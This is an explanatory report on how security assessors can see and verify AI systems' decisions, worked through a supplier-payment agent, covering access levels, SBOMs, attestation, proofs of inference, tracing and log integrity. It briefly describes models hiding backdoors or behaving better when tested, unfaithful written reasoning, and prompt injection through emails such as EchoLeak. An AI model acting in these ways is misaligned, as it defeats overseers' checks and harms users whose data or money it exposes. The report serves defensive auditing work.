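# Making the Decisions of AI Systems Visible for Security Assessment: Methods and Limits

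## What a security assessment asks of an AI system

A security assessment determines how well a system meets specific security objectives. In *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) describe three assessment methods. An assessor can examine documents, configurations and logs, interview the people who build and run the system, or test the system by running it under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. No single method is enough. Testing can give a more accurate picture than examination, but testers have limited time and avoid techniques that might damage the system, while attackers have neither constraint. Scarfone and colleagues conclude that testing is less likely than examination to reveal weaknesses in policy and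 configuration.

The assessor judges the system's security posture. NIST's glossary entry *Security Status* applies the term to a whole enterprise, including its people, hardware, software and policies and its ability to react as the situation changes. For a single AI system, it means how well the system, in its present configuration, resists misuse, compromise and unauthorised action. A model update or a new tool can quickly change that posture. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that every audit finding should state its assumptions and lapse when a key one fails.

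A model's accuracy is a separate question from its security. Accuracy is an average over the inputs that ordinarily arrive, so it doesn't measure how well a model resists inputs that somebody chose because they cause trouble. An agent that handles 999 invoices in 1,000 correctly is very accurate, but it is insecure if a fraudster can work out how to write the thousandth. Conversely, an error-prone agent may expose the company to little theft if a person must approve every payment. The two questions do overlap, since security also covers error; *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) quotes a textbook definition of security as building systems that stay dependable "in the face of malice, error, or mischance".

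Much of ordinary computer security carries over to AI. NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls, and its *COSAiS Use Cases* has separate entries for single agents and for groups of them. (An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, such as running code or sending messages.) NIST asked the public about agent security in early 2026, and *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents widely agreed that the basic principles still apply but need adapting. The request covered only agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", as Weslan Hansen reported for the trade outlet MeriTalk. A bank transfer would be one such change.

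### An agent that pays suppliers

A company might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads supplier emails, looks up purchase orders and bank details in a database, and can release payments. The model is only one part of the deployed system, and a change to any part can change who gets paid.

| Part | In the payment agent | What a change there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs | Alter behaviour throughout, with nothing different on the surface |
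| Serving software | Programs that load the weights, feed them text and return the output | Send requests to another model, or drop a filter |
| Instructions | Standing text that gives the model its job and its rules | Remove or weaken a rule |
| Tools | The database query and the payment function | Give the agent a new way to act |
| Retrieved data | Emails, attachments and supplier records that the agent reads during a task | Put an outsider's text in front of the model |
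| Memory | Notes that the agent keeps between tasks | Carry a false "fact" from one invoice to the next |
| Permissions | Limits that other software enforces, such as a ceiling on each payment | Raise the sum that one mistake can cost |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe a similar invented case in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. A financial advisory firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product for several weeks, then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the store of documents the assistant consults, hostile instructions in text it read, a model update, or a weak authorisation check on the transaction tool. A client would see the same behaviour whatever the cause. An assessor who studied only the model could clear it and still miss the corrupted entry or the weak check. Brundage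 and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error.

The payment agent's assessor has five questions to answer.

1. Is the approved system the one running? The company signed off a particular model, set of instructions and list of tools, and somebody may have changed one of them since. Software inventories help here, as does attestation, a signed statement, rooted in hardware, of what software a machine has loaded.
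2. What did it do? If 40,000 euros left on Tuesday, the assessor needs to know which emails the agent opened, which queries it ran, and when it called the payment function.
3. Why did it do it? The same payment could follow from a genuine invoice, a misread digit or a sentence that a fraudster planted, and each calls for a different remedy.
4. Can an outsider steer it? Anyone with an email account can put text in front of this agent.
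5. Does it hide behaviour that testing has not shown? Someone may have planted a backdoor, which stays dormant until a particular trigger appears, or the model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

All the old methods are useful here. Testers can start as outsiders, posing as a supplier with only an email address, and then take the position of a clerk who can edit supplier records. Scarfone and colleagues advise this order so that testers do not use insider knowledge in the outside attack. They also suggest testing on a duplicate of the live system, which is nearly essential when an agent has access to a bank account. Interviews cover what logs and tests miss. For example, only the accounts staff can tell an assessor whether the person who approves large payments reads them or just clicks.

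### Code, weights, activations and written reasoning

With conventional software, an assessor can, at least in principle, read the code to find out why the system made a decision. Suppose the payment service contains a rule that refuses any amount over 10,000 unless a second person has approved it. The assessor can find the line, see what triggers it, and test an amount on either side of the limit. Large programs are too long to read completely in practice, but a programmer can still say what any given line does.

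Weights have no such lines. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, approach the difference through a linear model that predicts a salary from age and schooling:

salary = a × age + b × years of schooling

Training picks the values of a and b. Each belongs to one variable, so anyone can see what it contributes. A neural network stacks many layers, and a typical layer takes a list of numbers x and computes

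h = f(Wx + c)

where W and c hold weights and f is a simple non-linear function, for example one that turns negative values into zero. The next layer takes h as its input, and so on. After dozens of layers, an individual weight usually corresponds to nothing that a person could name. Rudner and Toner point out that "black box" is not quite the right term for this. Anyone who has the file can look at every number, and the arithmetic is no mystery. The difficulty lies in getting from billions of numbers to a concept such as "this invoice looks forged". Researchers have matched some internal patterns to recognisable concepts, but nowhere near all of them.

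The network's weights stay the same from one email to the next, but it computes new activations (the h values in the formula) for every input. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that operators rarely keep these activations.

Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is ordinary text that many models produce while working towards an answer. The payment agent might write that the bank details in an email differ from those on file, that the supplier has explained the change, and that it will therefore update the record. An assessor can read that in seconds. However, the model generates this text in the same way as all its other text, and nothing in the process guarantees that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the payment.

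### Visibility, explanation and assurance

Visibility means that evidence of the system's decisions exists. Explanation means that someone can understand from that evidence why the system acted. Assurance means that the evidence supports a claim about the system, usually one that extends beyond the cases anyone has examined.

Having visibility, explanation or assurance does not guarantee having the other two. A copy of the weights makes all the numbers visible but explains hardly anything. A full account of how one forged invoice got through explains that payment but gives little assurance about the next forgery. Assurance is also possible without an explanation of the model. If the payment service refuses any account that a human has not confirmed, then the claim "no email can by itself send money to a new account" depends on a few readable lines of code and a check that they are in force,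 regardless of what the network computes. Assessments should probably base claims on permissions like this where possible.

Brundage and colleagues argue that the companies building the most capable models cannot earn well-placed trust just by publishing more information, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of these companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception by it. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level 1 and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They leave companies that only deploy someone else's model out of the scheme, but consider an audit of such a company fully credible only if somebody has audited the model it uses.

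### How much the assessor can see

The conclusions an assessor can draw depend on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes the main kinds of access. Black-box access lets the assessor send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the assessor inspect the weights and activations, train the model further, and compute gradients, which show how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. Documentary access, which the paper calls "outside-the-box" access, covers material about the system, such as source code, training data, deployment details and the results of internal evaluations.

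They argue against relying on black-box access first because the input space is so large. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible emails, so they have to guess which ones matter, and such guesses have proved unreliable for finding backdoors and jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safety training). Without further assumptions, a finite set of queries can prove that a failure exists but not that there are none. Black-box testing also doesn't show which part of the system produced a result. If the payment agent ignores a malicious email, the tester cannot tell whether the model resisted it or a filter removed it first, which matters if someone later switches the filter off. Finally, a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs to pass them while leaving the flaw in place.

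White-box access lets an assessor run more kinds of tests. With gradients, an attack program can calculate which change to an input pushes the model towards a mistake, while a black-box tester often has to try changes blindly. An assessor can also alter the activations directly, or fine-tune the model briefly to see whether an ability that the developer tried to remove comes back. White-box access can also provide evidence that a model lacks a particular flaw. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. If no classifier can recover a user's politics from the model's internal representations, that is stronger evidence against pandering than many transcripts in which the model behaves well. They acknowledge that the methods for reading these representations are imperfect. With documentary access, an assessor can find out what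 the developer already tested and what data the model was trained on, and focus on the gaps.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives black-box access more credit, treating it as the minimum for an informative audit, less risky than deeper access and valuable because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. This is partly right, because a fraudster faces the whole payment agent, including its filters and permissions, and studying only the weights doesn't show whether the payment ceiling works. But the paper goes too far in holding that black-box results are guaranteed to match behaviour in practice, since a model that recognises an evaluation may act differently outside one. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because both want at least black-box access. Black-box tests of the complete system are hard to replace for finding out whether an outsider can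 steer the agent, but they are weak at detecting hidden behaviour.

Access labels such as "black-box" and "grey-box" need checking in every audit because their meanings vary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts access as black-box even when evaluators see the model's written reasoning, which gives them much more than the answers alone. The meaning of "grey-box" varies even more. Casper and colleagues use it for partial access to a model's internals, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to logs, instructions, retrieved documents and tool records, but not internals.

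Access also tends to be divided among several parties. The advisory firm, for example, can match its logs against its document store and replay the components it controls. The model's provider can check whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator who has only the outputs must infer the cause from them, with much lower confidence. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes a similar division across the industry, in which no single actor sees everything and outsiders often observe behaviour that may never come up in controlled tests. Like the advisory firm, a company that rents the model behind its payment agent has extensive records but not the model's weights.

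### Does showing the system help attackers?

The usual objection is that the information an assessor needs would also help an attacker. If the payment agent's instructions exempt invoices under 5,000 from review, a fraudster who has read them can send invoices for 4,900.

Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing on military ciphers in 1883, argued that a system should not depend on secrecy and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. In modern cryptography, only the key has to stay secret. Hall and colleagues, who review how the field has defended this principle since, concede that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder. But nobody knows how to build flawless systems, and a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it. A company that relies on secrecy as its main protection therefore has a false sense of security, and it shuts out people who would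 have found and reported the flaw. Openness in this sense allows for coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and publishes it after a delay. The longer version of *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) adds a caveat from the security writer Bruce Schneier that open code helps only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly.

For a long time this position rested on experience. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, supply a proof, within a game-theoretic model. Hackers choose which system to search for flaws. Searching an open system costs nothing and searching a closed one costs something. Among the hackers who pick the same system, hacker i finds a flaw first with probability

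w(sᵢ) / Σⱼ w(sⱼ)

where s is skill and w increases with it. Good and bad hackers draw their skill from the same distribution, but bad ones tend to gain more from a find because they can exploit or sell it. They are therefore readier to pay the cost of searching the closed system, while good ones lean towards the open one. An equilibrium is a state in which nobody would gain by choosing differently. With enough hackers, in every equilibrium a good hacker is more likely to get to the open system's flaw first than to the closed system's, and a bad hacker is less likely to.

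Some of the assumptions fit AI poorly. The proof requires many potential searchers, which suits a widely used model better than one company's in-house payment agent. It also requires some good hackers for whom searching an open system is free. Most importantly, it treats a good hacker's discovery of a flaw as a gain for security because the flaw can then be repaired. A flaw in a model's weights may have no clean repair. Casper and colleagues note that training on the failing examples can leave the underlying problem in place, and some commentators think biosecurity, where vulnerabilities are also hard to fix, is a better comparison for AI than software is.

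Hall and colleagues themselves list places where the analogy fails. In ordinary security, a system's design is separate from the private data it holds. In an AI system, training data shapes what the model does, so full disclosure of the system can mean disclosing people's data, and even a partial release of the weights may leak some of it. It is also less clear whom the finder of a flaw should tell, since the developer, the owners of the data and the people it describes may want different things. Full disclosure of metrics can also make a system less useful. If a company publishes the rule its fraud filter uses to score emails, for example, senders can adjust their emails until they pass. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel for this in security. When weights are open, the gradient methods that strengthen a white-box audit also work just as well for an attacker.

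The case for publishing an AI system is therefore weaker than the case for publishing a cipher, but the case for showing it to an assessor still holds, because that doesn't make the system public. Casper and colleagues describe secure rooms on the developer's premises, confidentiality duties like those that financial auditors already accept, and interfaces that let auditors run white-box tests without copying the weights. Kerckhoffs's rule is also still useful for testing the design. The payment agent's assessor should assume that the fraudster has read the instructions, and then check whether a payment to a new account would still need human confirmation.

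## Checking which model and software are running

An assessor starts with an inventory of the system's components, because unlisted components would go unchecked. The assessor then compares the listed components with approved copies, gets evidence that the running machine has loaded those copies, and looks for faults in the code around the model.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software, the components inside those, and so on. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies set out what an SBOM should contain in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Each entry should give the component's name, version, producer and licence, and a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the file. SBOMs are most useful when someone discovers a new flaw. If the flaw is in a library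 that opens PDF attachments, the company can search its SBOMs to find out whether the payment agent uses it.

The producer of a program often writes its SBOM, but a customer or an outside firm can also generate one with a scanning tool. A tool that reads source code may find different components from one that reads the finished program, so the SBOM's author should state at which stage the tool ran. CISA asks authors to mark each missing item as unknown or deliberately withheld, because a customer would react differently to the two.

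In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidelines for AI. The guidelines add entries for each model, including its producer, the model it derives from, how the producer trained it, and a hash of its weights. Other entries cover outside services, security controls, the origin of the training data, and the flow of data between components.

An SBOM that follows all this guidance could still omit much of what matters about the payment agent. A company that rents its model has no copy of the model file, so it should record the file's hash as unknown. CISA lets SBOM authors leave out files that are not code, although they may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. None of the G7 elements specifically covers an agent's standing instructions or its memory. The working group considered an element for how autonomously a system acts but decided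 against it, while acknowledging that autonomy matters for security.

An SBOM also only lists what its author says the software contains. If the author signs it, the recipient can confirm who wrote it and that nobody has altered it since. But as CISA points out, its accuracy and completeness need separate checks, for example with tools that search the finished program for unlisted components.

### Hashes and signatures

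A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. Changing a single weight among billions produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. An assessor who hashes the payment agent's weights file and gets the approved hash can therefore be confident that the file is identical to the approved one.

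The approved hash must come from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who can replace a model on a download site can probably also replace the hash printed next to it. Developers can prevent this by signing the hash with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can verify it. A large model usually comes as many files, and the signature should cover a list of all their hashes. The list should include the small files that control how the software splits text into pieces and formats messages, since changing them can alter the model's behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

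Harmless changes also fail an exact comparison. For example, companies often compress weights to lower precision to save memory, which changes the file's hash. The assessor then needs a record of the conversion and an approved hash for the compressed file.

Signatures also can't detect anything that went wrong before signing. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted malicious code into updates for a network-management product, and the company then signed the updates and sent them to thousands of customers, whose software correctly found the signatures valid. An attacker can also poison a model's training data, which leaves no modified code for security tools to flag, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*. A developer who unknowingly trains on that data will sign the resulting model, which will pass every later hash check even if its weights contain a backdoor.

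### Remote attestation

A correct file on disk does not prove that the running program loaded it. Remote attestation provides much of the missing evidence by having the hardware sign a record of what the machine loaded. It typically works as follows.

1. As the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before launching it. A security chip, or the processor itself, adds each hash to a protected register.
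2. A verifier, which is a program the assessor controls, sends the machine a fresh random number. This prevents the machine from replaying an old answer.
3. The hardware signs the register's value together with the random number, using a private key that should never leave the chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the register's value with the approved one.

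Software cannot write to the register freely. It can only extend it, according to the rule

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

where H is the hash function, m is the hash of the next component, and ‖ joins two strings. The final value depends on every component and on their order. A malicious program that loads late cannot restore the value that an honest start-up would have produced, because it would have to reverse the hash function.

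The result covers only what the start-up process measured. It covers the model only if the serving software hashes the weights as it loads them and adds that hash to the register. Anything the agent reads afterwards, such as an email or a supplier record, is not measured. The measurement may also stay the same when an attacker exploits a flaw in an approved program while it is running. If the approved program is closed, a match shows only that the provider is running the same unexamined program as before.

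A provider could also attest one machine and send the customer's requests to another. To prevent this, the attested machine can generate a key pair and include the public key in its signed statement. If the customer encrypts requests with that public key, only the attested machine can read them.

These checks depend on trusting the hardware. In 2018 researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract attestation keys from Intel processors, and someone with such a key can forge the signed statements. Assessors may also see "attestation" in government documents, where it often means a vendor's written declaration, made without any measurement, that it follows secure development practices.

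### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A customer who rents a model receives text and nothing else. As Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes, the customer cannot tell which model wrote the text, whether the provider compressed the weights more than advertised, or whether it cut the answer short. A cryptographic proof of inference can settle these questions without trusted hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, a fingerprint that fixes them. For each reply, the server then proves that

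y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the reply, W the committed weights, x the prompt and r a random seed that the server did not choose. The proof system turns the model's arithmetic into equations and tests them at random points, where a false result would almost certainly fail. The verifier does not need the weights.

These proofs were far too slow until recently. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. It also cites an estimate, extrapolated from that result, that proving a reply of 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) would take about 18 days. The estimate assumed a separate proof for every token. Solberg proves the whole reply at once, which is possible because a model can process all positions of a finished text in a single pass. On one graphics processor, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32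 billion parameters. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents.

Proving inference on larger models involves more compromises. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a single run on a 70-billion-parameter model, in which the system proved only a sample of the layers. The largest model whose inference has been proved so far has 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. Anthropic produced the proofs with a system called FlashProve. Solberg says it handles windows of 1,024 tokens at about 111 tokens a second. By default, each proof checks only one token.

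The proofs also restrict what the provider can run. Ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and with how the server groups requests, so Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only integers. On a standard text benchmark, this version's top choice for the next token matched the original model's 86.3% of the time. The provider has to serve this slightly less accurate version because the proof does not cover the original. Sable's proofs also leak information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct a secret model, whereas FlashProve hides the weights.

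An assessor who can accept statistical evidence can use checks that need less computation than a cryptographic proof. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the server stores a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and a verifier who has the model recomputes the activations and compares them with the fingerprint. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision with no false alarms. Unlike a cryptographic proof, however, it offers no guarantee against a server that deliberately tries to evade the check.

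Six cents is trivial next to a 40,000-euro payment, so the company could reasonably ask for a proof whenever its agent releases a large sum. The proof would cover the instructions as well as the model, because Solberg's verifier must receive the complete input and rejects a proof if hidden text was added before that input. However, a fraudulent email is also part of the input, so the proof would only confirm that the right model read the email and decided to pay.

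### Analysing the surrounding code

The code around the model determines what the model's output can do. Static analysis examines this code without running it. For the payment agent, a static analyser can trace every route from the function that reads emails to the function that releases money, including routes no test has taken, and list those that skip the approval check. It cannot trace through the call to the model, because nothing in the code limits what text the model may return. The analyser can still be very useful for working out what the code would permit if the model returned the worst possible text.

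In dynamic analysis, testers observe the code as it runs. They can feed the agent thousands of emails on a duplicate system and record which files it opens, which servers it contacts and when it calls the payment function. This can expose behaviour that is hard to find by reading the code, such as that of a plug-in the program downloads only after it starts. But it covers only the paths the program takes during the test. Volkswagen's engine software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, and regulators missed this for years.

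Better tools can improve both methods, but there is a mathematical limit. Rice's theorem, published by the logician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, covers properties of what programs do rather than how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The payment agent gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose that someone has built a perfect checker, which can take any program and determine whether it would ever release money without approval. Take any program P that has nothing to do with payments, and write a new program Q:

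run P; when P finishes, pay one euro without approval

Q breaks the rule if and only if P eventually finishes, so the checker's result for Q would show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist. Any checker that takes all programs as input must pass some faulty ones, flag some sound ones, or sometimes give no answer.

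Designers of these tools must balance missed faults against false alarms. A cautious analyser treats every path as possible, so it finds every fault of the kinds it covers but also raises many false alarms. Designers of tools for everyday programming often accept some missed faults, because developers stop reading reports that are mostly wrong. An assessor who receives a report with no faults listed needs to know which kind of tool produced it.

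The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. A tool or a careful reader may well be able to prove that no payment bypasses approval in a payment service of 200 plain lines. Weights are hard to analyse because networks are large, which also limits formal verification of them. The theorem isn't the obstacle there, because one pass through a network always finishes.

In practice, assessors are far from the theoretical limit. In *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025), CISA and three bodies within the US Defense Department describe a gap between how fast manufacturers build software and how well anyone can verify what it does in normal, abnormal and hostile conditions. In one of their examples, twelve F-22 fighters lost navigation, fuel and communication systems in 2007 when an onboard computer crashed as they flew across the International Date Line. The agencies judge that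 SBOMs, vendors' declarations and monitoring are useful but give too little assurance for national security and critical infrastructure. Vendors often describe components vaguely or leave them out, and evaluators then skip things that matter.

The agencies were arguing for public investment, and they cite incidents rather than measuring the gap. Other evidence supports their case, though. Sandia National Laboratories' *The National Need for Software Understanding* (2025) describes a workshop where most experts thought that a 10- to 100-fold improvement was possible and that the obstacles were largely non-technical. NASA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (April 2026) still described the gap as widening.

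### Why clean source code is not enough

Computers run machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from source code. The compiler is itself a compiled program. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how to use this fact to hide an attack that even a perfect reading of the source code would miss.

He first changed the compiler's source so that it added a secret password to the login program whenever it compiled it. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this, so he also made the compiler recognise when it was compiling itself and insert both changes into the new copy. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source, leaving the source of both programs clean while each new compiler still carried the attack.

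Two methods offer partial protection. In David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, a tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an independent, trusted compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. With reproducible builds, several parties compile the same source and check that they get identical files. This check matters because intruders can tamper with the build process, as they did at SolarWinds, where a review of the stored source would not have found the change.

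Models lack an equivalent defence. Training turns data into weights somewhat as a compiler turns source code into machine code, but repeating the training of a large model is very expensive and generally doesn't produce the same weights. Even an assessor who could read all the training data would have no easy way to confirm that a given set of weights came from it.

### When the payment agent passes every check

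Suppose the company runs an open-weight model on its own servers. The weights match the approved hash, the developer's signature is valid, the attestation shows the approved serving software, and the analysis of the payment code found no problems.

An employee then edits the agent's instruction file. It used to require the agent to refuse any change of bank details until the accounts team had phoned the supplier. The edited version allows the agent to accept a change if the email gives a good reason. The weights and code haven't changed, so all the checks still pass, but the agent will now accept changes from persuasive fraudsters. The company can fix this by adding the instruction file to the inventory, having a second person sign each version, and making the serving software hash the file and start only if the hash is on the approved list. The same approach works for the list of tools and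 the permission settings.

Comparing against an approved version doesn't work for supplier records, because clerks change them every day. A fraudster might steal a clerk's password and replace a real supplier's account number in the database. Requiring a signature on every change wouldn't prevent this, because the fraudster would get a valid one through the clerk's account. When the supplier's next genuine invoice arrives, the agent looks up the account number and sends the money to the fraudster, even though the model and software are the approved ones and the agent has followed its approved instructions correctly.

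A tamper-evident log would help the company find out afterwards which account changed the record, and phoning the supplier could have stopped the payment. Hashes, signatures and attestation could do neither, because they show what a component is and where it came from, not whether it will behave well.

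## Recording what the system does

Suppose the fraudster with the clerk's password succeeds, and the agent pays a genuine invoice for 40,000 euros into the wrong account. Nobody notices until the real supplier asks for its money weeks later. The company then has to find out what the agent read, what it did and where the account number came from, using only the records it had already decided to keep.

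### Logs, spans and traces

A log is a list of time-stamped entries, each describing one event, such as "payment 3306 released". The payment agent leaves entries in several logs, because the email server, the software that runs the agent, the database and the payment service each keep their own. On a busy morning these logs collect thousands of entries from unrelated tasks, so matching the entries that belong to one task by time alone is slow and unreliable.

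Tracing solves this with a shared identifier. The software that runs the agent generates a random trace identifier when a task begins. Each operation in the task, such as a model call or a database query, produces a span, which records the operation's start time, end time and details. A span also contains its own identifier, the trace identifier, and the identifier of its parent, which is the span of the operation that started it. When the agent calls the payment service, it sends the trace identifier and its current span identifier with the request, and the payment service copies both into the spans it writes. A trace is the set of all spans with the same trace identifier. An assessor who searches for that identifier gets the original request, the model calls, the tool calls and the database writes as a single tree.

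If one service drops the identifier, the tree ends there and the assessor must again match times and amounts. A trace usually covers one task, but a disputed invoice may take several tasks. A conversation identifier connects their traces, and the monitoring company Honeycomb requires one on every span in a conversation.

### One payment in the OpenTelemetry format

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for these records so that one company's tools can read another's spans. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires every record of a model call to include the type of operation and the provider. Where possible, the record should also include the model requested, the model that replied, the number of tokens, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. The project's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework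 spans* adds the agent's name, identifier and version.

The table shows a shortened trace of Tuesday's payment. All seven spans share a trace identifier, and the letters stand in for span identifiers. The names of spans A to E follow the conventions for generative AI. The company's own software produced F and G.

| Start | Span | Parent | Name | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:00 | A | none | invoke_agent supplier-payments | Agent version 3.2, started by email 5120 |
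| 10:02:01 | B | A | chat model-x | Input: standing instructions and email 5120, containing invoice 8841. Output: a request to look up supplier 207 |
| 10:02:04 | C | A | execute_tool get_supplier | Argument: supplier 207. Result: account ending 7731 |
| 10:02:05 | D | A | chat model-x | Input: as in B, plus the result of C. Output: a request to pay |
| 10:02:09 | E | A | execute_tool release_payment | Arguments: 40,000 euros, invoice 8841, account ending 7731. Result: payment 3306 sent |
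| 10:02:10 | F | E | approval | J. Meyer approved at 10:31:40 |
| 10:31:41 | G | E | INSERT payments | The payment service wrote payment 3306 to the database, using its own account |

The account number in the payment matches the one that the database returned in span C, so the assessor should next find out who last changed supplier 207's record. The trace does not show this, because the change came through the clerk's account days earlier and involved no agent. The database therefore needs its own change log, showing the old value, the new value and the account used for each change.

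The model's name in spans B and D may also be wrong, because the software calling the model can record only the name it requested and the name in the reply. OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded provider may differ from the real one, since many hosting platforms accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models. Confirming which model ran requires attestation or a proof of inference.

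The format is still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, still marked them as in development, and had released no official version from it by 21 August. Earlier versions also renamed fields. For example, version 1.37 replaced the field for the AI "system" with one for the provider's name, according to the database company Greptime (2026). A search that uses only the new name will miss older records without producing an error, so an assessor should ask which version each part of the system used, and when.

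### What the record has to contain

OpenTelemetry does not record the text of messages, the standing instructions or the list of available tools by default, so much of the "Details" column for the model calls would be empty unless the company switched these on. The default record would show that the agent called a model twice on Tuesday morning and how many tokens it used, but not what the email contained. That is enough to investigate why an agent is slow or expensive, but not enough to investigate a fraud.

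| Security question | What to record | In the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Whose text did the model read? | Every input with its source, such as the email's sender and identifier | Optional for the text; the company may need to add the source |
| Which model and agent made the decision? | Versions and settings | Yes, where available |
| Which rules did the agent have? | The full instructions, or a hash that matches a stored copy | Optional |
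| What did the agent do? | Every tool call, with its arguments and result, including failed calls | Fields exist |
| Whose authority did it use? | The account and its permissions at that moment | The company must add this |
| Who approved the action? | The approver, the time, and what the approver saw | The company must add this |

TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, an article in a company newsletter, explains the gap in the last two rows. The conventions suit a developer who wants to know which version of the software failed. An auditor also wants to know who authorised the agent to act, under what limits, and whether those limits held. The record of an approval should include what was on the approver's screen. If J. Meyer saw only the supplier's name and the amount, the approval is not evidence that anyone checked the account number.

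Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start with the possible causes of an incident and identify the information needed to distinguish them. They group the causes into the system's design, the circumstances of the task, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. They want a log of the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and the code that passes text between the model and its tools. If a filter deleted half of an email, for example, a record of the model alone would make the agent look careless when the filter was at fault.

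For tools, the proposed record would also include the calls the agent attempted, any errors, how the agent got access to the tool, and the tool's state before and after. Some of this never appears in an activity log. For example, an agent that works through a web browser may leave only screenshots, which would not show that somebody accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Developers should also log the changes in each new version so that an investigator can check whether a recent update introduced the problem.

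EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, shows why investigators need such records. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues found two explanations that fit the public information. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's written reasoning, though that reasoning might not reflect how the model actually produced its output. To judge whether the repair was adequate, the investigator would also need documentation of Microsoft's defences.

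Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and deployers keep complete records for a default period and extend it when an investigation needs more time. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. They suggest longer periods from the start where an incident is more likely or would be more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can buy things through a user's accounts. The payment agent falls into this group, and a supplier with 60-day payment terms may not chase a missing payment until well after a 30-day record has been deleted.

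Some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements under which the provider normally stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible. These customers can still keep their own traces, but the traces will lack anything the provider never sent back, which may include the model's full written reasoning.

### Detecting altered records

An intruder who can change supplier records may be able to change logs too. A hash chain makes this detectable. For each new entry, the recorder computes a hash from the entry and the previous hash:

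h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function and h_0 is a fixed starting value. The protected register used in attestation grows by the same rule. Take a log with three entries:

- e_1: clerk K12 opens the record of supplier 207
- e_2: clerk K12 changes the account to 7731
- e_3: the agent pays 40,000 euros to account 7731

The recorder stores the hashes h_1 = H(h_0, e_1), h_2 = H(h_1, e_2) and h_3 = H(h_2, e_3) next to the entries. An intruder then changes the second entry from e_2 to e_2′ to blame clerk K15. If the intruder changes nothing else, anyone who recomputes the second hash gets h_2′ = H(h_1, e_2′) and can see that it differs from the stored h_2.

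But the formula is public, and someone who can edit the entries can usually edit the hashes too. The intruder replaces h_2 with h_2′ and h_3 with h_3′ = H(h_2′, e_3). The log is then consistent, and nobody could detect the change from the log alone.

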